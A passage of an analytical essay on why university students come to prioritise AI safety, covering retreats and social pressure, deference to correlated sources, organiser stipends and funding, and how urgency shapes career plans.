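| Status | Approval and invitations | Older members asking believers and doubters for equally good reasons |
| Deference | A better answer than the student could work out alone | Learning that the trusted people disagree, or that they all rely on the same source |

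Most students who say they care about AI probably mean it, whatever first led them to that belief. Highly engaged members rate AI higher than less engaged members do in the EA Survey, which people fill in privately. If students were only pretending in front of their friends, the pretence should mostly disappear in a private survey.

### Banerjee's retreat

Banerjee took Columbia's introductory course in the spring of his first year and felt he had found people who actually cared about improving the world. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He got into both, and was on his way to California three months after getting involved in EA.

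He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations and felt welcome. He felt lost at the retreat, where people kept discussing strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his views much after any single conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he "couldn't help but be convinced". He went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety, and soon became president of the Columbia group.

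His doubts developed over several months. After rereading some well-known criticisms of EA, he decided that he had been "duped". He also noticed that people at the retreat and at later events had rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety. Once he stopped saying it, they expected him to explain himself.

Banerjee thinks retreats make people too receptive to unusual ideas. Newcomers in an unfamiliar place don't want to stand out by contradicting the organisers. They hear arguments for AI safety for five days and have no time to look up the counterarguments, so they have to trust the people around them. If they read them when they get home, they start with an unusually strong belief that the people at the retreat were right.

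Deference seems to have been the main influence on him during the retreat, since he describes trusting confident people on subjects he couldn't judge. The social rewards came mainly afterwards and may have sustained his belief.

A retreat isn't enough to convert people. As president, Banerjee hosted one for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn who had just finished the introductory course or were still taking it. He thought the atmosphere was good, but he convinced none of them to take EA seriously and felt that he had failed. Nearly everyone at this retreat was new, whereas at the first retreat he had been a newcomer among believers. That difference is consistent with social influence, although the people at the first retreat had also chosen an event about longtermism.

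Some people who run intensive events agree that the setting makes minds easier to change. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, said the Center deliberately created a similar atmosphere. Many of its staff were extremely worried about existential risk, but the commenter never heard them apply their techniques to AI safety. They taught participants how to think and let them reach their own conclusions. The commenter was alarmed that EA retreats might be using the same intensity to promote a particular cause.

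Student AI safety groups now hold intensive events of their own. *Are we cooked?*, a participant's account of a 2026 workshop run by the Harvard and MIT groups, describes the workshop as one of a few that take students from campus reading groups and "calibrate their focus by surrounding them with other like-minded people". Students who attend these workshops have at least chosen an event that is openly about AI safety.

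Banerjee wrote his account after resigning, and says that feelings of disillusionment and betrayal made its tone more aggressive than he intended. People who regret a belief have a reason to blame the way they acquired it. He had also reread criticisms including Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), which warns that student groups reward agreement. That essay may have influenced how he remembered the retreat, so the two aren't completely independent evidence. A commenter who found that Banerjee's description matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly" isn't a completely independent source either, because the match included things they hadn't noticed before reading it.

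### When should a newcomer defer?

A first-year student can't master machine learning, development economics and moral philosophy in eight weeks. One commenter wasn't surprised that most students end up with the movement's most popular view, because beginners are poorly placed to do original work on comparing causes. They can only review other people's arguments, which can look much like deference from the outside.

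Banerjee is more comfortable when a newcomer picks a mainstream cause, such as climate change, after an introductory course. Another commenter objected that the newcomer is still deferring, but to society at large, and that the process that makes causes mainstream isn't very reliable either.

Relying entirely on one's own judgement has risks too. Banerjee quotes Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, warning that most people shouldn't make a habit of "taking ideas seriously", meaning acting on all the major implications of a new idea. People who can't yet tell good arguments from bad ones may talk themselves into something terrible.

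Deference works well when the people a student trusts know the subject and have reached their views separately. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that AI safety is the most pressing problem, which is odds of 1 to 9. The student then meets some people who each judge such questions correctly 70% of the time, and all of them say that it is. If they made up their minds independently, the student should update like this:

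*new odds = old odds × (0.7 ÷ 0.3)ⁿ, where n is the number of people*

Five such people would raise the probability from 10% to 88%. But if all five took their view from the same report, they count as one person, and the probability should rise only to 21%, even though the student still hears five confident people.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. When people estimate a quantity, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, and their errors are correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

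*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. If *r* is 0.5, thirty people are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more people would never raise the equivalent number above two.

Another problem is that Banerjee's retreat was for longtermist community builders, most of whom would have told him that AI safety came first whether or not they were right. Near-unanimous agreement in such a group is very weak evidence, even if every member is thoughtful and well informed.

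### Do the people students trust share their sources?

The closest thing to a survey of deference on AI concerns timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, who named the three people or sources they deferred to most and could include themselves. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

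Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and a forecasting model called Bioanchors into a single cluster because they rely on similar assumptions or arguments. A student who consulted all four would get fewer than four independent opinions. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters.

On the other hand, the answers varied more than Clarke had expected, and more people claimed to have their own view. They may have exaggerated, since people in these circles admire independent views. Another forum user thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people don't like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. The respondents were volunteers, not a sample of students, and the survey covered when advanced AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be.

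Academic researchers also find that people in the community read much of the same material. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four practices that hold it together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

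The paper opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student organisation, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and online debates, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student realises only later that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping what companies and governments think about AI. The story is plausible, but it can't show how common this path is because the researchers invented the student.

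In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that newcomers tended to read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's work. Researchers also posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Ahmed is a critic who thinks that universities and other institutions "fell for this hype". Her paper appeared in a First Monday issue on AI and power, which *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces as a challenge to the influence of a few industrialists. Still, her account of what newcomers read fits at least Harvard's EA group, which read *The Precipice* together.

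A shared reading list isn't a flaw in itself. Physics students all use similar textbooks, but physicists in many countries have tested what those textbooks contain, often while competing with one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a much more tightly knit community, in which many Bay Area researchers have friends, colleagues and partners in the same few organisations, and a small circle of donors with ties to EA pays for much of the training. It warns that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer isn't a hostile outsider, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's main funders.

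These close ties also have advantages. A researcher who already knows a colleague can skip the vetting and share results at once, which matters because AI changes within months. Until recently, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", so its members had few others to talk to.

Despite these ties, AI safety experts disagree on important questions more than newcomers may realise. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected, though many interviewees still considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat. MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied to Banerjee's essay that EA's core researchers were often much more uncertain than the general "vibe" suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, were quite sceptical about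 existential risk from AI.

So a student who deferred carefully to these experts would be less certain than Banerjee was after his retreat. His mistake was mainly to treat the mood of one event as expert opinion, and less to defer in the first place.

Forecasters have suggested ways to keep opinions adopted from others from looking like independent ones. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples of honest wording, such as saying that one is simply using Cotra's forecast because she seems to have thought about it most. In a note in *Broad timelines*, the writer says they usually state probabilities closer to their own view, before adjusting for other people's, to avoid "deference cascades". In a cascade, people count each person who adopts an estimate as new support for it, so confidence grows without new evidence.

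### Does agreement earn more credit than good reasons?

Some members say that caring about AI brought advantages. The student who left a restarted EA club because other members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety also saw that members who prioritised AI found it easier to gain recognition from senior people in the city's EA group, make connections and get funding. The student felt sure that pretending to prioritise AI safety would bring in money from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), but never tried it, so this doesn't show how CEA decides what to fund.

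Other members had the opposite experience. One remembered that senior people didn't take them seriously because they had agreed for sloppy reasons, and another had seen this from both sides. A third said senior members in the San Francisco Bay Area had often pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and to answer counterarguments.

Both accounts can be true, because people respond differently in different settings. The member from the Bay Area thought that unexamined agreement won approval mostly from group leaders and other students, especially in casual conversation. In those conversations, an unusual opinion prompts questions in a way that saying AI is dangerous does not. Undergraduates probably spend far more time with other students than with senior researchers, so the researchers' strict standards may not keep them from agreeing without examining the arguments.

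A fair test would compare how people treat equally weak arguments for and against AI safety. One commenter admitted to noticing bad arguments more readily when the conclusion seemed wrong to them. This is an ordinary bias, but in a group that mostly agrees about AI, it means doubters face more questions than believers. Another commenter remembered feeling pressure to agree as a newcomer who couldn't yet argue well, and suspects that parts of the community were less open to them because they sometimes disagreed anyway.

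People whose views are rarely questioned may never learn the arguments against them. One commenter asked several people in AI-focused EA jobs for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer. The commenter considered the charitable explanation that people can't give strong arguments against gravity either, but longtermism is far less well established than gravity. MacAskill, one of its leading advocates, calls it "highly non-obvious".

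### Alice, Bob and the number of engaged members

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that student groups can favour agreeable people without meaning to. Hawking, who had known about EA for years but found the local university group off-putting, illustrates this with two imaginary students at the first session of an introductory course. (This Alice has nothing to do with the former Atlas fellow.)

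Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and many others with a complete theory of what matters. She expects each to have arguments she can't immediately answer, so she enjoys the discussion but suspends judgement. She is unimpressed when she challenges an assumption and the facilitators thank her, don't really reply, and build the rest of the session on it. Hawking heard a similar story from a friend who took an introductory course at another university.

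Bob has come to university without much direction and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. EA offers him important work and a close group of friends who share his values. He isn't sure the arguments are right and wouldn't know how to tell, but he wants them to be right.

Hawking thinks organisers choose Bob because they measure success by the number of "highly engaged" members they produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser has ten spare hours. Trying to win over someone like Alice takes all ten hours and works 20% of the time, while with someone like Bob it takes two hours and works 50% of the time. The ten hours would then produce an average of 0.2 engaged members like Alice or 2.5 like Bob. The organiser should still choose Alice if she would eventually do more than 12.5 times as much good as Bob, but a count of engaged members doesn't measure how much good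 each will do.

The effect can build up, because new members become organisers. Hawking imagines a method that produces ten engaged members a year, two of whom then use it themselves. If each organiser is active for one year, one organiser leads to 32 after five years, all of whom learned the same approach. Hawking worries that EA would gradually lose its critics, but doesn't claim that this has definitely happened.

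MacAskill raised the same measurement problem in his reply to Banerjee. He said that people want their local group to succeed, and that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk, and worried that he would think very differently if he had ended up in another social environment. He added that, to someone who expects the world to end soon, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful".

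One organiser told Hawking that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. Someone who expects a catastrophe may think doing so is justified. But it undermines the student's reasons for deferring, because the student assumes the organiser would mention the argument's weak points.

In a reply, James of the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, questioned whether organisers really chase numbers. Most of those he knew had only a few hours a week for EA, and their groups were too small and chaotic to maximise anything. He accepted that organisers often favour people who already agree, but thought this was because those conversations are easier. The result for Alice is the same, but if he is right, tired organisers need more time rather than a better target.

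Another commenter called Hawking's story of Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and proposed a different pair, Cindy and Dennis, in which the independent sceptic joins EA and the aimless believer joins something else. The criticism is fair, since studies find that people attracted to EA tend to enjoy hard thinking. The story also doesn't explain why Bob ends up in AI safety in particular, since he would have taken up malaria if the organisers had been passionate about that.

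Part of the answer may be that recruiters have more reason to look for future AI safety workers, because the field benefits most from complete commitment. Hawking thinks one person who works on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely consider it important, and doubts that the same is true in government. Commenters on Banerjee's essay said that global health charities can pay people outside EA to hand out bed nets, while work on existential risk needs people who care enough to figure out for themselves what to do. One commenter warned that a movement could fill up with people focused on AI safety because it had recruited them, not because AI was the right priority.

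Another commenter suggested a thought experiment for introductory courses, in which EA begins separately in 100 countries whose movements can never contact one another. If nearly all of them came to prioritise AI, the arguments would probably be the main explanation. If they chose many different priorities, chance and social influence would be better explanations.

### How organisers respond

The head of CEA's university groups team took Banerjee's criticisms seriously, and apologised because he had attended one of the team's events. She said CEA most often turned down groups because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. Interviewers test this by raising several counterarguments. Applicants who fail can read more and apply again. She admitted that the screening makes mistakes, and that CEA sometimes accepts students who don't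 understand an important argument because it expects them to learn.

This is good evidence that CEA doesn't want organisers who only repeat slogans. It doesn't show how often the screening works, and an organiser who can answer every objection may still put a lot of pressure on a newcomer.

She also defended retreats, though she called them "high-variance". Students rarely have time in an ordinary week to think about big ideas and what to do about them. At a retreat they can meet people who have already changed their careers, which makes changing their own seem possible. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt that she didn't belong, which she considers a fault, but she still found them hugely valuable. She was glad to have another community to go back to, where people challenged her new ideas, and she encourages students to have one too.

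MacAskill's solution was to give AI safety its own movement, so that EA could concentrate on asking how to do the most good. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that this has partly happened on campuses, where AI safety groups often displace EA groups. A student who joins an AI safety group at least knows what the organisers believe, but commenters pointed out that separating the groups could narrow the range of opinions in each.

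An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems Banerjee described. The small group there didn't run introductory courses or try to turn students into EA members. It helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier, a website with advice on donations and a cybersecurity algorithm, and had held a hackathon on AI governance. The organiser thought "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title for Banerjee's essay.

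A university group can operate without much pressure to agree, as Waterloo's does. But Waterloo's group runs no introductory course, so we can't infer from it that the kind of course Banerjee criticised is harmless. Banerjee says he knows about other groups only from talking to organisers at selective American universities.

Former members are likely to overstate social pressure, and organisers are likely to understate it. People who leave unhappily have more reason to write about pressure than people who drift away, and they may reinterpret friendly encouragement as manipulation. Organisers have reputations to protect, and students who feel pressure to agree may not tell them about it. The most convincing testimony is therefore testimony that doesn't suit the speaker's own side, such as Banerjee's report that his own retreat convinced nobody, or MacAskill's admission that he feels the pressure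 too.

Independent interviews with undergraduates in EA would help, but most existing interviews are with other groups. For a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa interviewed five people from online AI alignment communities about their concerns. To find out how often undergraduates feel pressure to agree, a researcher with no ties to EA would need to interview everyone who started a particular course, including those who stopped coming after the first week.

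## Do money and career prospects draw students in?

Money has helped students run groups, travel to workshops and try research, but it is probably only a small part of why ordinary group members come to worry about AI. Most of them seem to have received nothing more than free food, books or travel. Grants may still have influenced them indirectly, by affecting which groups existed and who had time to lead them. Pay also matters more for careers now that some AI safety work pays very well.

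### Scholarships and free trips

Some of the largest awards went to teenagers. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship accepted fewer than one in 40 applicants and offered its 100 fellows up to $50,000 each. According to 34th Street Magazine, the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Evan Osgood, the Penn student, attended the 12-day programme in Berkeley.

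Non-Trivial, another programme for high school students with money from Open Philanthropy, has awarded scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. Samuel Ratnam, who attended both programmes, says Non-Trivial convinced him about AI safety. He told the magazine that Non-Trivial's worksheets seem to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He therefore gives the teaching more credit than the scholarship, though he might never have applied without the money.

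University students more often received free travel and events. In 2023, the Global Challenges Project ran three-day workshops on existential risk and paid students' expenses. The Anchorage Daily News also reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research. Most students would have encountered smaller perks, such as free bubble tea at a half-hour introduction to Stanford's AI safety seminar.

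### The $80,000 student organiser

The same newspaper article said that a new Open Philanthropy fellowship could pay undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. Very few students could have earned that much, because it was a full-time rate. Open Philanthropy listed a full-time starting range of $45,000 to $80,000 for American undergraduates and paid part-time organisers proportionally. According to its later terms, most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less.

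A student who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would work 450 hours. Americans usually count a full-time year as about 2,000 hours, so the student's pay would be:

*$45,000 × (450 ÷ 2,000) ≈ $10,000, or $80,000 × (450 ÷ 2,000) = $18,000*

Some EA members made the same mistake as the newspaper. One commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, an essay by Dave Banerjee, the former president of Columbia's EA group, calculated that British undergraduates must be getting about £50 an hour. The pro-rata rate was roughly £16 to £24 an hour.

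The pay was still unusual, since nearly all student clubs rely on volunteers. The American range came to $22.50 to $40 an hour, while a commenter from Haverford College remembered campus jobs paying $9 or $10. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and expected the campus newspaper to attack the group if it found out. By late 2024, the fellowship typically paid American undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour, or about $9,500 to $12,000 for 450 hours.

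Few students received this money. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts its grants for 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million. If all of that had gone to part-time organisers at $14,000 a year, it would have paid for fewer than 500 student-years of work across every kind of group in the programme. The students who took those groups' courses weren't paid.

### What replaced organiser pay

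Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications for stipends for undergraduate organisers at the end of 2024, for AI safety groups as well as EA groups. Its surveys of organisers had found that the stipends helped, but that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of them. Some organisers didn't like to mention theirs. The funder thought organisers who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

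One critic replied that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness shouldn't give up a cost-effective grant to look frugal. Another commenter thought the funder's concern was reasonable, because a group that wants to make people more altruistic may put them off by paying its leaders. Paying leaders could therefore have made some students less interested in EA and AI safety.

Students can still get money for events. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took over paying EA groups' expenses, and Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced a programme for AI safety groups in July 2025. The table also includes two full-time fellowships, one from Coefficient Giving and one from the AI company Anthropic. Almeida (2026) gives the terms of the Anthropic fellowship in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*.

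| Offer | Who it is for | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| CEA group funding | EA university groups | Set amounts for snacks, retreats, banners and similar costs. When CEA took over, it had no stipends for part-time organisers but was considering them. |
| Pathfinder Fellowship | Organisers of AI safety and AI policy groups | $500 per group to start, then a budget planned with a mentor. Some graduate students can also get a stipend. |
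| Century Fellowship | People early in their careers, but rarely current undergraduates | At its launch in 2022, at least $100,000 a year in funding for two years. |
| Anthropic's AI safety fellowship | People starting in May or July 2026 | $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month of computing power for research. |

Most groups receive Pathfinder's money through a card with a spending limit rather than a payment into an organiser's bank account. According to the *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, the money can cover anything from computing power to pizza. An undergraduate who starts an AI safety group today can therefore get a budget and a mentor from the programme, but not a wage.

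### Why funders recruit for AI more than for poverty

Funders recruit students for AI safety largely because they think the field lacks people more than money. Donations can't supply committed AI safety workers as easily as they can buy bed nets. In August 2022, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that they had plenty of money for longtermist projects, few people motivated to work on them, and possibly little time to spend the money usefully. They also had some evidence that student groups could supply the people. In a survey of people working on the projects they valued most, respondents divided the credit for their careers among everything connected with EA that had influenced them. EA groups received 6–7% of the credit, about two-thirds to three-quarters of which went to student groups.

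Student groups received 4–5% of the total, which is a lot for something that costs little to run. But the survey covered people who had ended up in the work the funder wanted, so it couldn't show how many students the groups had failed to interest or had put off.

Zabel gave an example in which raising an organiser's wage from $20 to $35 an hour makes their group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. At 450 hours a year, the raise costs $6,750. On average, the funder would need to give 20 raises, costing $135,000, to get one more very strong group for a year. Zabel was fairly confident that this would be a good use of money if there were no other drawbacks, since an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. She wasn't sure that higher pay would have this effect, but thought the experiment was worth trying for a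 few years.

One objection is that this fills EA with people who work on AI, whether or not AI is the most important problem. A commenter on Banerjee's essay called the reasoning self-fulfilling, because if nobody builds a community focused on poverty, nobody will learn what it could achieve. Another replied that EA had already built one, and had found that a shortage of people held back longtermist work more than work on poverty.

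But a cause that needs money can also benefit from recruiting students, since they may become donors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group costs $20,000 a year and each year persuades one student to give $5,000 annually for ten years. That would bring in $50,000 for every $20,000 spent. The group could still raise more than it costs after subtracting what the student would have given anyway and discounting the later donations.

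The talent shortage is therefore a good reason to recruit for AI safety but a weaker reason not to recruit for work on poverty. Open Philanthropy's organiser fellowship was open to EA groups that focused mainly on present-day problems, but its money came from the longtermist budget, and its terms described the programme as supporting topics relevant to the long-term future.

Funders still want to bring people into the field. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz told science faculty in *Open call* (2026) that Coefficient Giving wanted projects that help new talent start working on advanced AI. *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised funding for scholarships, courses, workshops and retreats on global catastrophic risks and EA.

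### Does the money attract people or free their time?

Money could increase students' involvement in AI safety by attracting people, freeing their time, biasing their beliefs or making a career in the field seem possible. Of these effects, only bias is a direct reason to distrust what students believe. A student who comes for free food may still hear a good argument, and a student who uses funding to replace a part-time job may already have been convinced.

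Free food and travel attract people but don't necessarily persuade them. The organiser of the University of Illinois group thought nobody would have come to its meetings without free food. A typical member approved of EA, apart from AI safety, but planned to leave the work to others and take a job at a company such as Amazon or Nvidia. After a funded trip to a conference in Boston, several members who didn't share the movement's priorities suggested that the organiser find grants to pay them about $100 an hour for technical projects.

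A commenter on Banerjee's essay, a former Columbia student who now donates, worried that generous pay would attract leaders who only wanted the money. Companies have the same problem, but they can review performance and dismiss people, which a student club usually can't do. Someone replied that organisers had to learn about the fellowship, apply and pass an interview, so few people were likely to become organisers just for the pay. Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly by August 2022, which suggests that applying was far from a guarantee of funding. It had also heard that low pay had put off some promising people.

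Money doesn't keep everyone interested, either. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that CEA gave the club "a bunch of grant money" and put her in touch with mentors. She found the mentors too keen to win converts and resigned because she disliked feeling "instrumental".

Banerjee says being paid didn't make him take his role more seriously. He doubts that other organisers worked much longer hours for the money, since most of those he knew came from wealthy families. He suggests paying only students who need the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

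Open Philanthropy's surveys found a larger effect than Banerjee expected. On average, organisers reported that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours. The funder described the increase as "not enormous" but "substantive", and some people could not have organised a group without the money. The surveys relied on self-reports, and people who want to keep a stipend have a reason to say it helps. But the surveys covered many more organisers than Banerjee knew.

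For some students, the stipend replaced another job. One organiser who replied to CEA's announcement had expected to need paid work, and didn't think they could combine a job, a degree and a new EA group. The organiser, who ran the group alone, called the grant "the single most important thing" that made it possible. Another commenter cited a 2024 survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs and worked an average of 14.5 hours a week. Many paid organisers spent almost exactly that long on their groups.

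The head of CEA's university groups team similarly held several part-time jobs at university until a stipend allowed her to spend the time on her EA group instead. In her last semester she no longer needed the money, so she stopped taking it.

These accounts are compatible with Banerjee's. A stipend frees a lot of time for a student who would otherwise work in a café, but none for a student with rich parents. Ending stipends may therefore leave more groups run by students who can afford to volunteer, who then gain experience that helps them get jobs in the field. Paying only students in need would avoid this, but CEA found need hard to track and required organisers to request its stipends.

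### Can a stipend change what someone believes?

Some members fear that money affects organisers' beliefs without their noticing. A commenter on Banerjee's essay compared this to a disease that comes on slowly. An organiser who believes that funders prefer groups that promote AI safety might start to emphasise AI, feel uncomfortable about promoting something they only half believe, and gradually become more convinced, which removes the discomfort. The commenter thought the risk grew with the amount of money. If many EA employees had once been paid organisers, their small biases could add up across the movement.

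This could plausibly happen without anyone lying or a funder demanding agreement, but nobody has shown how often it does, and Banerjee himself stopped prioritising AI safety after being paid to run a group. The founder of an AI safety group may also have been convinced before applying for a grant, in which case the belief led to the money.

Researchers could have used Open Philanthropy's applications to test this. It turned down 31 of the first 78 organisers it assessed. If those who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly failed started with similar views, but the successful group later became more worried about AI, the grants probably had some effect. Part of that effect might come from spending more time on AI safety rather than from wanting to please a funder.

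Bias among paid organisers could also affect students who receive no money. Organisers choose speakers, lead discussions and decide whom to encourage, so even a few biased ones could change what hundreds of students hear. Those students might not realise that the person teaching them has a financial reason to favour AI safety.

### The collapse of FTX as a test

AI's average priority rating in the EA Survey rose between 2022 and 2024, even though EA lost one of its largest donors when FTX collapsed in November 2022. If belief in AI safety depended on money, it should have fallen. Pedersen and Moss found that animal welfare was the only other cause whose rating rose over those years.

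This is evidence against the crude idea that members cared about AI because FTX paid them to. But the test has several problems. ChatGPT came out the same month and may have raised concern about AI more than the loss of money reduced it. Different people answered the two surveys, and few of them were undergraduates. People can also keep a belief long after the grant that encouraged it ends.

Other funders kept paying, too. Open Philanthropy, which had launched its organiser fellowship only a few months before the collapse, continued to make grants through 2024, so a student organiser may not have noticed a shortage. Funding for the field has since become very large. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a trainee position with the funder, the funder's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

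Less money could have raised AI's rating compared with other causes. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the loss of funds may have contributed to the survey's ratings of different causes moving further apart after 2020. Members may be happy to support almost every cause when money is plentiful, but have to choose when it is short. If so, they would have protected the causes they already cared about most. This would explain the rise in animal welfare's rating better than the release of ChatGPT would, although a change in who answered the survey could also explain it.

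The end of stipends for undergraduate organisers could provide a cleaner test. Open Philanthropy expected few of its grants to pay undergraduate organisers beyond the summer of 2025, but funding for AI safety groups' expenses continued. Researchers could compare groups that lost paid undergraduate leaders with groups that had always relied on volunteers. If the groups that lost paid leaders shrank but their members' views stayed the same, the money had mainly paid for organisers' time.

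### From a poorly paid cause to a well-paid career

Money can't easily explain why EA's leaders first took up AI safety. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that in 2016 there was little money or status to gain from focusing on AI risk. Open Philanthropy then built up the field because it was already worried about that risk. Students who joined later found grants and jobs that the first supporters didn't have.

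AI safety work can now pay well. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, which is more than three times what the best-paid part-time organisers earned in a year. Fellows study topics such as how to supervise advanced AI systems and understand what happens inside them. The company expects them to produce publishable research by the end, so the fellowship is probably out of reach for most students who have just finished an introductory course.

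A high salary is also worth less to a student who probably won't get it. If 3% of applicants succeeded (an invented figure, though close to the rate for Atlas), the expected pay from one application would be:

*0.03 × $65,000 ≈ $2,000*

The pay alone isn't a strong reason to plan a career around AI safety, since many students could earn as much from an ordinary summer job. Applying may still make sense for someone who cares about the work or wants the experience.

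Funders complain of a talent shortage, but a commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement described EA jobs as very competitive. Both can be true if organisations need people who can lead a research project, but most applicants are beginners who still need training. A student who hears only about the shortage could badly overestimate their chances.

A well-paid job can also lead students to act on a belief they already hold. A student who thinks AI is dangerous may stick with a safer career plan until they see a way to earn a living working on the problem. Bergal and Zabel wanted the Century Fellowship to have this effect on community builders by making community building "a highly compelling career path". Coefficient Giving accepts fellowship applications from undergraduates who expect to finish or leave their degree before the fellowship starts.

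Poor prospects elsewhere, which many of the Harvard students in Hirabayashi's survey feared, could have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computing student has a 90% chance of getting an ordinary programming job and a 40% chance of getting one in AI safety, and that both pay $100,000. Choosing AI safety costs the student $50,000 in expected income. If AI reduces the chance of getting the programming job to 60%, the cost falls to $20,000. The student would still expect to earn less in AI safety, but would give up less income to act on their concerns.

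The same student might also look for work that makes AI more capable. If those jobs pay as well and are easier to get, money will draw students with no particular concern about safety to them instead.

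## Does the framing of urgency move students?

Urgency has changed a few students' plans. Those who expect dangerous AI within a few years sometimes stop studying because they doubt they have time to finish a degree. At the University of Pennsylvania, some of the people who ran the EA club took leave from their studies to work on AI safety. It is much less clear that urgency makes students worry about AI in the first place. Organisers often describe the danger and how soon it may arrive together, so the effects are hard to separate, and the main experiments on how to describe AI risk measured what people liked rather than what they did.

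### What a deadline does to a career plan

A short deadline matters more to a student than to most other people who might help. A donor can give money this week, and an experienced engineer can change jobs within months. A student's main contribution is decades of future work, usually after several years of training, so a short deadline removes the years when the student would have been most useful.

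Take a student with three years of study left. If the outcome will be settled within five years, the degree uses up 60% of the available time, but with thirty years to go it uses up only 10%. Finishing the degree is still the better choice if it makes the student good enough at the work to compensate:

*break-even productivity = time available ÷ (time available − years of study)*

| Time available | Share taken by three years of study | Working years left | How productive a graduate must be, compared with someone who starts now |
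|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 2 | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 30% | 7 | 1.4 times |
| 30 years | 10% | 27 | 1.1 times |

This assumes that people who leave university are useful from the first day, which is rarely true. If they need two years of training, they have only three useful years out of the five, and a graduate who can start immediately needs to be only 1.5 times as productive to match them. If everyone needs at least five years of training, neither route produces anything in time. The deadline is then a reason to do something that requires little preparation, such as campaigning, or to work on another problem.

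Nobody knows how much time there is, and that uncertainty is a reason to finish the degree. A student might see a 20% chance of having five years and an 80% chance of having thirty. Leaving now would give an average of 25 years of work, and studying for three more years first would give 22, so the degree only has to make the student about 14% more productive to make up the difference. Work may matter more if time is short, because fewer people will be ready. But even if each year counts for five times as much in the five-year case, the degree only has to make the student 23% more productive. On these grounds, leaving makes sense for someone who is fairly confident, rather than merely worried, that the deadline is short.

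A leave of absence is a smaller sacrifice than dropping out, since the student can usually return. Students can also do research without leaving, as Evan Osgood does at Penn.

### Which dates do students hear?

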